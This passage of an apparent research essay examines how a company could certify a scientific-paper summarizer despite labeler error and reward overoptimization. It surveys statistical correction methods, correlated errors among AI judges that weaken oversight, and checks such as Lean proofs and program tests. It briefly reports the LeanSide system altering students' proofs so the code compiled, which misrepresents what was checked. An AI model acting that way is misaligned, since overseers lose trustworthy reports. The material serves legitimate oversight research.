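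Nobody has shown that ordinary labelers are that reliable. Stiennon and colleagues reported 77% agreement between labelers and researchers, which is far from one mistake in 1,600, although that figure is for choosing between two summaries rather than detecting faults.

The two-worlds argument applies to this number as well. Anyone who says the labelers are reliable on ordinary summaries is claiming that our world is like A, and the labels cannot support that claim. Someone who recognizes every kind of fault would have to check about 4,800 approved summaries and find no bad ones before the company could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,600. The audit is more worthwhile under the reply's proposal, because the reference stays fixed and one audit serves every later policy within the limit. Statistical correction can also produce more precise estimates from a small answer key.

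The reply doesn't help at all in two situations. The first is when labelers skip the methods section for every summary, because they then make errors on causal claims even in summaries that haven't been optimized. The second is when the company trained the reference on demonstrations that the same labelers had approved, because the reference then already reflects a round of selection for what pleases them.

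### Experiments that stipulate the truth

True value is hard to obtain, but Gao and colleagues could plot it against KL divergence because they defined it themselves. They used the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, as the ground truth, or "gold" reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking whichever one this model scored higher as preferred, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. L and V are therefore identical by definition, so label error is zero and the whole gap between proxy and gold scores is learning error.

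The design makes sense for studying learning error, because human labels are expensive and a gold model can grade any number of outputs at any distance from the reference. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a simulation in which a small model imitating a large one represents a large model imitating the far larger "human RM" (reward model). But the simulated human can't be wrong, so the company can't learn from the results how often its labelers are wrong.

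The quality of the reference drops out too, because Gao and colleagues set the reference's average gold score to zero. For best-of-n, they fitted the curve

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. If the company somehow knew α and β for true value, it would know how far it could optimize before the policy became worse than the reference on average. It still would not know whether the reference was acceptable.

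Later researchers have mostly kept the design and trained new gold models. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters on two sets of human preferences and reported a validation accuracy of 75.2%. The model disagreed with the human choice in about a quarter of the validation comparisons, but the experiment treated its choices as correct by definition.

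Raychev and colleagues built their gold judge from a model with 32 billion parameters and 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They say that agreement on human stories does not establish that the judge is reliable on what the policies wrote later. A small follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive. Cieślak and Łubiński used no learned judge in one of their test domains, because an exact procedure could decide whether a candidate met the condition. The summarizer's company has no such procedure.

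### One study's check on its own evaluator

Researchers who don't stipulate the truth have to construct it, and at some point they have to stop checking. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four language models 200 questions each. Half the questions had known answers. The rest were about things like invented people, fictional diseases and future events, so they had no known answer and the right response was to decline. To find out which signals best reveal a fabricated answer, Mason and Anand compared response length with *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each successive word.

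They knew which questions had answers, but they still had to grade each of the 800 free-text responses. Their first evaluator, a program that searched for the expected answer and for phrases of refusal, was only 68.8% accurate. For example, it did not recognize "not a real syndrome" as a correct rejection. They replaced it with a system that matched answers more carefully and passed the unclear cases to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model that was also one of the four under test. Mason then graded a blind random sample of 80 responses himself and agreed with the system on 75.

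Nobody outside the study checked Mason's grades. Mason and Anand disclose this and acknowledge that their own theory applies to their evaluation. The theory concerns a supervisor who sees only a model's text and cannot practically check an obscure claim. True and fabricated claims look the same to that supervisor, so no amount of text-only data can distinguish them.

Whether the check was good enough depends on what the grades are for. Five disagreements in a sample of 80 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 2% to 14%. In the main comparison, using entropy rather than length to choose which responses to verify gave accuracy 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points higher. That result can hold despite a fair amount of grading error if the errors affect both methods equally. The five disagreements also nearly canceled out, with the system too generous in two cases and too strict in three.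 A certificate has no second method to compare against, so it depends on the absolute rate, and an uncertainty of several percentage points would be far too large for a requirement of 1 in 1,600.

### The regress, and two replies from philosophy

The company could hire a statistician to audit its labelers, but the statistician has limits too, and a skeptical customer could ask who audited the statistician. Mahran observes that certifying an evaluator's limits takes a sharper evaluator, who faces the same problem, so the regress has "no privileged end point". Adding more judges does not necessarily help. Mason and Anand prove that if each judge sees only what the previous judge passed on, later judges can't draw any distinction that earlier ones missed. The proof does not cover a judge who goes back to the original material, as the statistician would by reading the paper.

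Philosophers face the same problem when they ask whether we can trust our senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines checking someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The natural way is to look, which already relies on sight. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, since someone has to look at the photograph. Suppose we compile a long list of perceptual beliefs, find that 97% were true, and conclude that perception is reliable. Alston calls this argument *epistemically* circular, because we can obtain the premises only by relying in practice on what we want to prove. It is not *logically* circular, since the conclusion is not among the premises.

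Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. He assumes that a perceptual belief is justified if it arises from experience in the usual way and nothing overrides it, even if the believer is not already justified in thinking that perception is reliable. The premises can then be justified independently of the conclusion and pass that justification on to it. But he concedes that the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source. And if we insist on showing that every premise is justified, we soon need the conclusion as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular.

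The company would be making the same kind of argument if it listed the summaries its labelers approved, had the same labelers confirm that each one is sound, and concluded that the labelers are reliable. On Alston's terms, that could justify trusting them only if nothing overrides their verdicts. The failures that made the company want a limit are a reason to doubt the labelers, unless those failures were confined to optimized outputs. Even then, the argument wouldn't serve as a certificate for a regulator or customer who doubts the labelers, because Alston says it cannot persuade such a person.

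Alston's account is also encouraging, because the problem he describes arises for *basic* sources of belief, where every otherwise good argument for a source's reliability has to use premises from that source. Perception is plausibly basic, but a group of labelers is not, because other people can read the methods sections and later experiments can show whether a supposed cause was real. Luchetti, in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, likewise finds the threat where there is no independent way to check that a procedure measures what it is supposed to. The company's reasoning is circular because it uses only one source, so it can avoid the circularity wherever it can find another.

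The philosopher of science Hasok Chang offers a different reply, based on the history of the thermometer. A thermometer gives correct readings only if its fluid expands evenly as it warms, but testing that requires already knowing the temperature. Different fluids can give very different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, reproduces a comparison of three thermometers that all agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26.

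In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He tested which kind agreed best with others of its own kind, because one situation cannot have several temperatures. The air thermometer did best. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Chang does not regard this as final proof, since someone could always have varied a further condition. Chang calls the wider process *epistemic iteration*, which The HPS Podcast summarizes as inquirers starting from an imperfect position and using what they learn to correct it.

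The company could imitate Regnault by giving the same summaries to several groups of labelers, with different instructions and amounts of time, and dropping any grading method that gives inconsistent grades. This would remove careless grading but would not reveal a blind spot that all the groups share, just as Regnault's consistency test did not establish that air expands evenly. The NYU notes quote Chang on the methods that rivaled Josiah Wedgwood's clay pyrometer, an early instrument for measuring furnace heat. Chang judged that each rival was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

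That agreement was evidence because the methods relied on different physical processes, such as the expansion of air and the time an object takes to cool. Labelers with the same habits, and models trained on their labels, are not independent in this way. For iteration to work, each round would need some evidence that could contradict the labelers. The company would also have to accept the errors of the early rounds, but a certificate has to be right before release.

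The forum post *Recursive Quantilizers II* applies iteration to reference policies directly. Humans supply the first scoring function and the first safe distribution for a quantilizer, and the systems selected in each round supply both for the next. Each round can raise the risk of catastrophe by a factor of 1/q. If these factors compound, with q = 0.1, a one-in-a-million risk reaches a bound of 100% after six rounds. The author hopes that each round will recognize catastrophes better than the last, so that the added risks shrink quickly enough to stay small in total, but has no argument that they would. A follow-up comment proposes continuing only when a round lowers the chance of catastrophe, perhaps by half. The systems from earlier rounds would estimate that chance, so, according to the comment, it is critical that the initial system can evaluate risk well. In the summarizer's case, the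 labelers would supply that initial evaluation.

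## Estimating the evaluator's error rate

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is using a test that makes mistakes, and their arithmetic works equally well for labelers. An evaluator's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of good outputs it passes. If a share p₀ of the reference's summaries is bad, the share f that the labelers flag is

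$$f=\mathrm{Se}\,p_0+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p_0)$$

The first term is the bad summaries they catch and the second is their false alarms. Solving for p₀ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p_0=\frac{f+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when an evaluator flags good and bad outputs at the same rate. The denominator is then zero, and the flags give no information about p₀.

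### One evaluator of known accuracy

The company's labelers flagged 20 of 1,000 summaries. If they raise no false alarms, their specificity is 1, and the true rate is 2% divided by their sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Truly bad under the reference | Worst case for best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 81% |

False alarms pull the estimate down. If the labelers wrongly flag 1% of good summaries, about half of their flags are mistakes, and the estimate for a sensitivity of 0.5 drops from 4% to 2%. If they wrongly flag 2%, the estimate is zero. The company can easily check for false alarms by having an expert reread the 20 flagged summaries. Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because the missed faults are among the 980 summaries that the labelers passed.

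A sensitivity measured elsewhere may not apply. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the correction requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy in the application at hand. Suppose the company plants 100 summaries with wrong numbers among the real ones, and the labelers catch 90. Their sensitivity to wrong numbers is 0.9, but the table needs an average over the faults the reference actually produces. If the labelers catch every wrong number but miss every unsupported causal claim, their sensitivity is 0.5 when the two faults are equally common and 0.2 when causal claims are four times as common. (In the earlier argument about two worlds with the same labels, sensitivity was 1 in world A and 0.5 in world B.) *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's error rates in the estimate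 and allows them to differ between regions of the output space, but someone still has to supply those rates or limits on them.

### Measuring accuracy with a small answer key

Suppose a scientist who reads every paper in full grades 1,000 random summaries from the reference and finds 40 bad ones. The labelers had flagged 20 of those and none of the good ones. Suppose also that a model judge with exactly the labelers' habits has flagged 2% of another 100,000 summaries, so the flagged rate has almost no sampling error. The estimated sensitivity is 0.5, but because it comes from only 40 bad summaries, anything from 0.34 to 0.66 is plausible. The Rogan–Gladen correction then puts the true rate of bad summaries between 3.0% and 5.9%. Using the 100,000 extra grades this way gives a slightly wider range than the scientist's count alone, which puts the rate between 2.9% and 5.4%.

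*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test uses the answer key to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then calculates the flagged rate expected from a model exactly at the limit. It lowers that threshold to allow for sampling error in both the key and the judge's grades, and certifies the model only if the observed flagged rate is below it. For a limit of 6%, the company's threshold drops from 3% to 2.2%, so the reference passes with an observed rate of 2%. For a limit of 5%, the lowered threshold is 1.8%, and the reference fails. Even with a 6% certificate, best-of-16 could still mislead 63% of the time.

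If the company accepts a 5% risk of a false certificate, the test guarantees that the chance of certifying a model at or over the limit is at most 5% plus a remainder, which shrinks as the judge grades more outputs and as the key gains more bad and more good ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare. For example, if the true failure rate is 4%, a key of 100 summaries would contain about four bad ones. Labelers with a sensitivity of 0.5 would catch all four about one time in 16. When they did, their estimated sensitivity would be 1 with an estimated variance of zero, and the test would treat them as perfect.

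Feng and colleagues also derive when their test is more likely to certify a good model than a test that uses the human labels alone. For large samples and a judge with no false alarms, their condition reduces to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Se}}{1-\mathrm{Se}}>\frac{(\alpha/p_0)^2}{1-p_0}$$

where α is the limit. Since p₀ must be below α for the model to deserve a certificate, the judge has to catch more than half of the bad outputs. If the true rate is half the limit, it has to catch more than 80%.

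The experiments tested small toxicity classifiers on two collections of online comments and the safety of replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with Llama models as judges. The rate of false certificates stayed at about 5%, and reliable judges made it considerably easier to certify good models. An idealized version of the test, given the judge's exact error rates, did better than any practical method because practical methods have to estimate those rates from a key.

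### How many expert labels a judge can save

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same two sets of grades without estimating sensitivity at all. It takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average correction found on the key:

$$\hat p_0=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

Here s is 1 for a truly bad output and $\tilde s$ is 1 for a flagged one. N is the number of outputs with only the judge's grade, and n is the number in the key. The company's estimate is 2% plus 20/1,000, or 4%. The method works even if the judge is badly biased, because the key measures the bias and the formula corrects for it. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the method usually certified good models more often than their own test did, although it reveals less about the kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

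The standard error is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for the key alone. This is the precision the company would get from a key of about 1,960 summaries, so the judge has nearly doubled the value of the scientist's work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased estimator using pass/fail grades from random samples can beat a tuned version of this method. They also proved that the gain in effective sample size is at most

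$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. For the three sensitivities in the table, the limit is a factor of 9.8, 1.96 and 1.2. So the judge saves the most expert work when it misses few faults, and very little when it misses most of them.

The paper's best-known result is that the factor cannot exceed two if the evaluator is right at least half the time but no more often than the model's outputs are good. Dorner and colleagues had new, leading models in mind, which are likely to be better at a task than the older models that judge them. In fault detection, an evaluator that approves everything is right as often as the outputs are good, so the limit of two applies to any evaluator that makes at least as many mistakes as blanket approval would. The limit does not apply to the company's labelers as long as they raise no false alarms. If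 they also wrongly flagged 3% of good summaries, they would make more mistakes than blanket approval, and the limit would apply.

Dorner and colleagues' 2024 experiments used a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot comparisons. With pass/fail grades, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of verdicts did somewhat better. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The proofs also cover labels from crowdworkers, another cheap substitute for expert labels.

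A judge's rate of agreement with experts is a poor measure of how much work it saves. If 2% of summaries are bad and a judge flags 2% at random, it agrees with the truth 96% of the time and gets the overall rate right, but it saves no work because its grades are unrelated to the true ones. Even a judge that halved the work would not help much with a demanding certificate. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,600 takes 4,800 summaries, and halving that would still leave 2,400 papers to read.

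All these methods treat the answer key as the truth. If the scientist also skipped the methods sections, the key would list 20 bad summaries, all of which the labelers had flagged. The estimated sensitivity would be 1, the correction in prediction-powered inference would be zero, and both methods would return 2%. Feng and colleagues state that they certify models relative to the key, including any biases of the people who labeled it. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) extends prediction-powered inference from averages to tails, such as the mean cost of the worst 5% of outputs. That is closer to what the bounds on expected cost require, but its language-model tests used a larger language model's labels as the truth. The company would still need a key whose labels do not depend on the labelers' judgement.

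### Several evaluators and no answer key

A single evaluator's grades cannot reveal its own bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point for model judges that compare pairs of outputs. Quality and the judge's preferences about presentation are "perfectly confounded" in the comparisons, so separating them requires an assumption about one or the other. The company can test that assumption with a few trusted labels. With two or more evaluators, it also has a record of where they disagree, and statisticians have found ways to estimate error rates from disagreement alone.

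*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates clinicians' error rates from medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Applied to summaries, the method starts from a rough guess about which ones are bad, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each labeler's error rates. It then computes the probability that each summary is bad from those rates, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

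For example, suppose three labelers each catch 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and 2% of summaries are bad. If two labelers flag a summary and the third passes it, the weight for "bad" is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 and the weight for "good" is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, so the probability that the summary is bad is 52%. In the next round, the summary counts as 0.52 of a bad summary when the method estimates how often each labeler catches bad summaries.

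Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the labelers err independently on summaries of the same true quality. The method divides the summaries into the two groups that best explain the pattern of agreement. If all three labelers approve summaries with unsupported causal claims, those summaries receive the same grades as good ones, so the method puts them in the good group and overestimates the labelers' sensitivity.

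Hui and Walter found another way to do without a key, which veterinary researchers still use to evaluate tests for animal diseases. They apply two tests to two populations. With two groups of labelers, A and B, and summaries from two fields of research, the probability that both groups flag a summary in field i is

$$\mathrm{Se}_A\,\mathrm{Se}_B\,p_i+(1-\mathrm{Sp}_A)(1-\mathrm{Sp}_B)(1-p_i)$$

There are similar expressions for A alone, B alone and neither. The four probabilities in a field add up to one, so each field gives three independent quantities and two fields give six. There are also six unknowns, which are the two sensitivities, the two specificities and the true rates in the two fields. One field alone would give three quantities for five unknowns. With a third group of labelers, one field would be enough according to the rule in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis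 diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, because it would give seven quantities for seven unknowns.

The estimate can be wrong even when there are enough equations to solve for it. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions that the true rate differs between populations, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently given the truth. A shared blind spot can violate the last two without showing in the data. Suppose that 1% of genetics summaries and 2% of nutrition summaries have visible faults, and that each group of labelers independently catches half of them. Another 4% of the nutrition summaries make unsupported causal claims that neither group notices. The model then fits the data perfectly with a sensitivity of 0.5 for both groups on both kinds of summary, and the method gives a fault rate of 2% for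 nutrition when the true rate is 6%.

Later versions of the method allow some dependence between tests. But *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of tests for a disease of pigs, warns that the estimates always depend to some extent on the statistical model chosen. If no labeler flags a fault, the grades can't determine how much dependence there is between labelers.

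*Capture–recapture* is the simplest of these methods. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake. The company can do the same with faults. Suppose labeler A flags 20 of the 1,000 summaries, labeler B flags 25, and both flag 10, with no false alarms. B caught 10 of A's 20, which suggests a sensitivity of 0.5 for B. B's 25 flags would then be half of the total, so the estimate is

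$$\frac{20\times 25}{10}=50$$

bad summaries. Between them the labelers found only 35, so the method has inferred 15 that neither found. This is a real advance on trusting A alone, and it raises the worst case for best-of-16 from 28% to 56%.

Now suppose that another 50 summaries make causal claims that neither labeler can recognize as unsupported. The flags are unchanged, the estimate is still 50, and the truth is 100. The worst case for best-of-16 is now 81%. In general, the estimate equals the true number multiplied by

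$$\frac{\mathrm{Se}_A\,\mathrm{Se}_B}{\Pr(\text{both flag}\mid\text{bad})}$$

If there are 100 bad summaries, A's sensitivity is 0.2 and B's is 0.25, so independent labelers would share about 5 catches. A and B share 10, which halves the estimate, even though the correlation between their misses is only 0.29. If they instead specialized in different faults, they would share fewer catches than independent labelers and the estimate would be too high, which is a safer error for a certificate.

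### How often evaluators make the same mistake

Whether evaluators err independently can be tested, and researchers have studied this extensively for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and other common features.

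Shared mistakes also matter between a judge and the model it grades. In the same study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models and measured how similar each judge's mistakes were to each model's. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as capabilities increased. If the company's summarizer and its model judge come from similar training, the judge is likely to be weakest on the faults the summarizer produces.

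Later studies express the loss as an effective number of independent evaluators. For k evaluators whose errors have an average correlation of ρ̄, it is

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

If the average correlation ρ̄ stays the same, adding evaluators cannot raise the effective number of independent evaluators above 1/ρ̄. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, with more advanced judges from different companies.

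| Study and evaluators | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, main test | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ten judges from open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These correlations cover all the items each study graded, including false alarms, so they don't directly give the correlation between misses on bad outputs. Still, most of them are above the 0.29 that halved the capture–recapture estimate. The effective number summarizes lost information but, as Hossain and colleagues point out, does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members even though its effective number was only 2.6 votes.

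Unanimous verdicts can be particularly misleading. Kohli's nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Many of the items were ambiguous, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the effective number of independent judges was also about 2.0 on a set of comparisons with definite answers. Dawid and Skene's method didn't help much. It was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote on the main test, and at best it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would have achieved.

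Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones, a better result than the models'. The human figure may be too high, because the annotators' majority served as the answer key, so any mistake that most of them made was not counted.

The three advanced judges tested by Hossain and colleagues were 91% to 93% accurate, well above the open models, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company, so using several companies does not ensure independence. A low correlation doesn't prove that judges are independent either. In a controlled test, the researchers reversed the answer key on selected pairs so that the response a group of biased judges already favored counted as wrong. Reversing a fifth of the pairs lowered the measured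 correlation from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent, but 21% of the choices supported by at least three-quarters of the judges were wrong.

A separate experiment suggests why a model judge might share the blind spots of its underlying model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) introduced faults, such as swapping a cause and its effect, into good answers to 500 hard questions. They asked a smaller and a larger model to repair the answers, with and without simulated user feedback about the fault. They then gathered cases where the smaller model succeeded only with feedback, and asked the larger model to choose between the smaller model's two attempts. The larger model picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the fault by itself, but 72.2% of the time where it had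 needed feedback.

The larger model still beat chance on the harder group, so it had some ability to detect these faults. Some faults may also be harder for everyone, both to repair and to judge. Another model judged which repairs had succeeded, although human annotators mostly agreed with it on the artificial faults. Even so, the result is bad news for a company that wants to use one model both to write summaries and to find the mistakes it could not avoid.

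### When another evaluator helps

A sensitivity of 0.5 can mean that labelers overlook half of all faults through inattention, or that they always notice one half and can never notice the other. If each labeler independently overlooks half of the faults, five together will catch about 97%. If all five have the same blind spot, they will catch 50%, the same as one labeler would.

According to Mahran, an additional evaluator lets a group tell more outputs apart if and only if it separates at least one pair of inputs that no existing member separates. For the company's causal claims, another labeler who reads only the summaries does not meet this condition, but someone who reads the methods sections does, even if that person is careless about numbers and less accurate overall.

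The most accurate evaluator is not always the best one to add. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of advanced judges and those of open models. Adding five open models to six advanced judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, better than the six advanced judges alone but worse than the best three alone (93.3%). The weaker judges added new information but also many mistakes, and a majority vote can overrule the only evaluator that detects a fault.

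To look for blind spots, the company could instead set aside every summary that any evaluator flags and have an expert check it against the paper. Adding an evaluator would then never reduce the number of faults caught, and the expert would remove any extra false alarms. An evaluator who reads the methods sections might flag 20 causal claims that every labeler had approved, and the expert might confirm that all 20 are faults. The company would then know that at least 40 of its 1,000 summaries are bad. To set an upper limit, it would still need to know how many faults the new evaluator and the labelers all miss.

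## Checking against outcomes that need no judgement

Facts recorded elsewhere might reveal faults that all the company's evaluators miss. Clinical trial registries, for example, record whether a study assigned its participants at random. If a paper has a registry entry, the company can look this up and mark a causal summary of an unrandomized study as misleading. Labelers can identify which summaries make causal claims, even if they can't tell whether the studies support them. The registry entries would differ between the two worlds in the earlier argument, even though the labels are the same.

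The lookup works only for papers with an entry, and it is sometimes wrong, since some unrandomized studies do support causal conclusions. Other sources of labels have similar gaps:

| Source | What produces the label | What it leaves out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed answers | A query to a database of records | Questions the records don't cover, and errors in the records | Seconds, once the database exists |
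| Proof checkers | A program that checks each step of a formal proof | Whether the statement is the one wanted | Usually minutes, once someone has stated the theorem formally |
| Program tests | Running a program and comparing its results with expected ones | Behavior that no test covers | Usually minutes, once someone has written the tests |
| Planted faults | A record of what someone changed | Faults nobody thought to plant | As long as the evaluators take to grade |
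| Later consequences | Events after release | Outputs that nobody follows up | Often years |

### Answers computed from records

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. The questions asked, for example, for the efficiency reported in one paper, the median across many papers, or the trend over several years. The correct answers came from database queries over 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems built on the same small language model answered every question. One answered from memory, four retrieved passages from papers, and the sixth could also query the database. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct.

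A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded the answers under three conditions: with only the question and answer, with the material the answering system had retrieved as well, and with the computed answer. The database system was the most accurate of the six, with 52.6% of its answers correct. When the judge saw only the question and answer, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and put the system's accuracy at 66.4%. When it also saw the queries and their results, it caught some mistakes, such as a query that computed a mean when the question asked for a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the computed answer, it accepted 0.8%.

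When the judge saw the queries, its overall figure for the database system was 52.2%, almost exactly right, because the wrong answers it accepted offset the 24.2% of correct answers it rejected. Nobody could have identified these mistakes without the key. Regrading wouldn't have exposed them either, because the judge repeated 97.7% of its verdicts when Han and colleagues had it regrade a sample of 300 answers under this condition.

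The key also has to cover the system under test. Across all six systems, the unaided judge accepted 11.1% of wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of correct ones. It rejected 33.6% of the database system's answers. From these three rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the database system an error rate of about 5%, but the true rate is 47.4%. The estimate fails because most of the wrong answers behind the overall 11.1% came from systems that retrieved text, and the judge accepted only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from those systems.

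Even a computed key contains human decisions and errors. Someone chose to count a median as correct if it is within 5% of the computed one. The researchers also found 13 records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers about cells for indoor or dim light. Six of the 755 answers depended on those records, but leaving out those six questions barely changed the results.

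### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write formal mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, and nobody has to understand the argument or trust its author. This is probably the closest any source comes to a label that needs no judgement. Lean also works on very hard problems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides Lean statements of 50 research theorems without formal proofs. Within seven weeks of its publication, other teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them, mostly using AI.

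Lean cannot check whether a statement is the one its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One faulty version omits the condition that the set is not empty. It is false, so any attempt to prove it should fail and expose the mistake. Another says only that for each point in the set, some point in the set has a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because we can choose the same point, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

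Experts make such mistakes too. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one, but AI audits found mistakes in 11. For another seven, the audits found that the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested automatic translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2 as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning by two model judges. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures. Newer models do much better. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54, but a further review found real translation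 errors in only four of those, so most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes.

How a check handles bad outputs matters most for a certificate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a small student error, such as a missing matrix transpose, stopped the Lean code from compiling. The system corrected the error to make the code compile, so Lean was no longer checking what the student had written.

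### Program tests

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of coding ability, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Three experts reviewed each problem before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

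In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for one fix to the code-checking tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could recall the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A program might therefore pass only because the model remembered the answer.

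The flawed problems amount to about 16% of the whole benchmark. But OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so its audit was much better suited to finding tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept wrong ones. Accepting wrong programs is the dangerous error for a certificate. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. It estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI's AI-assisted review put that figure at 4.1%.

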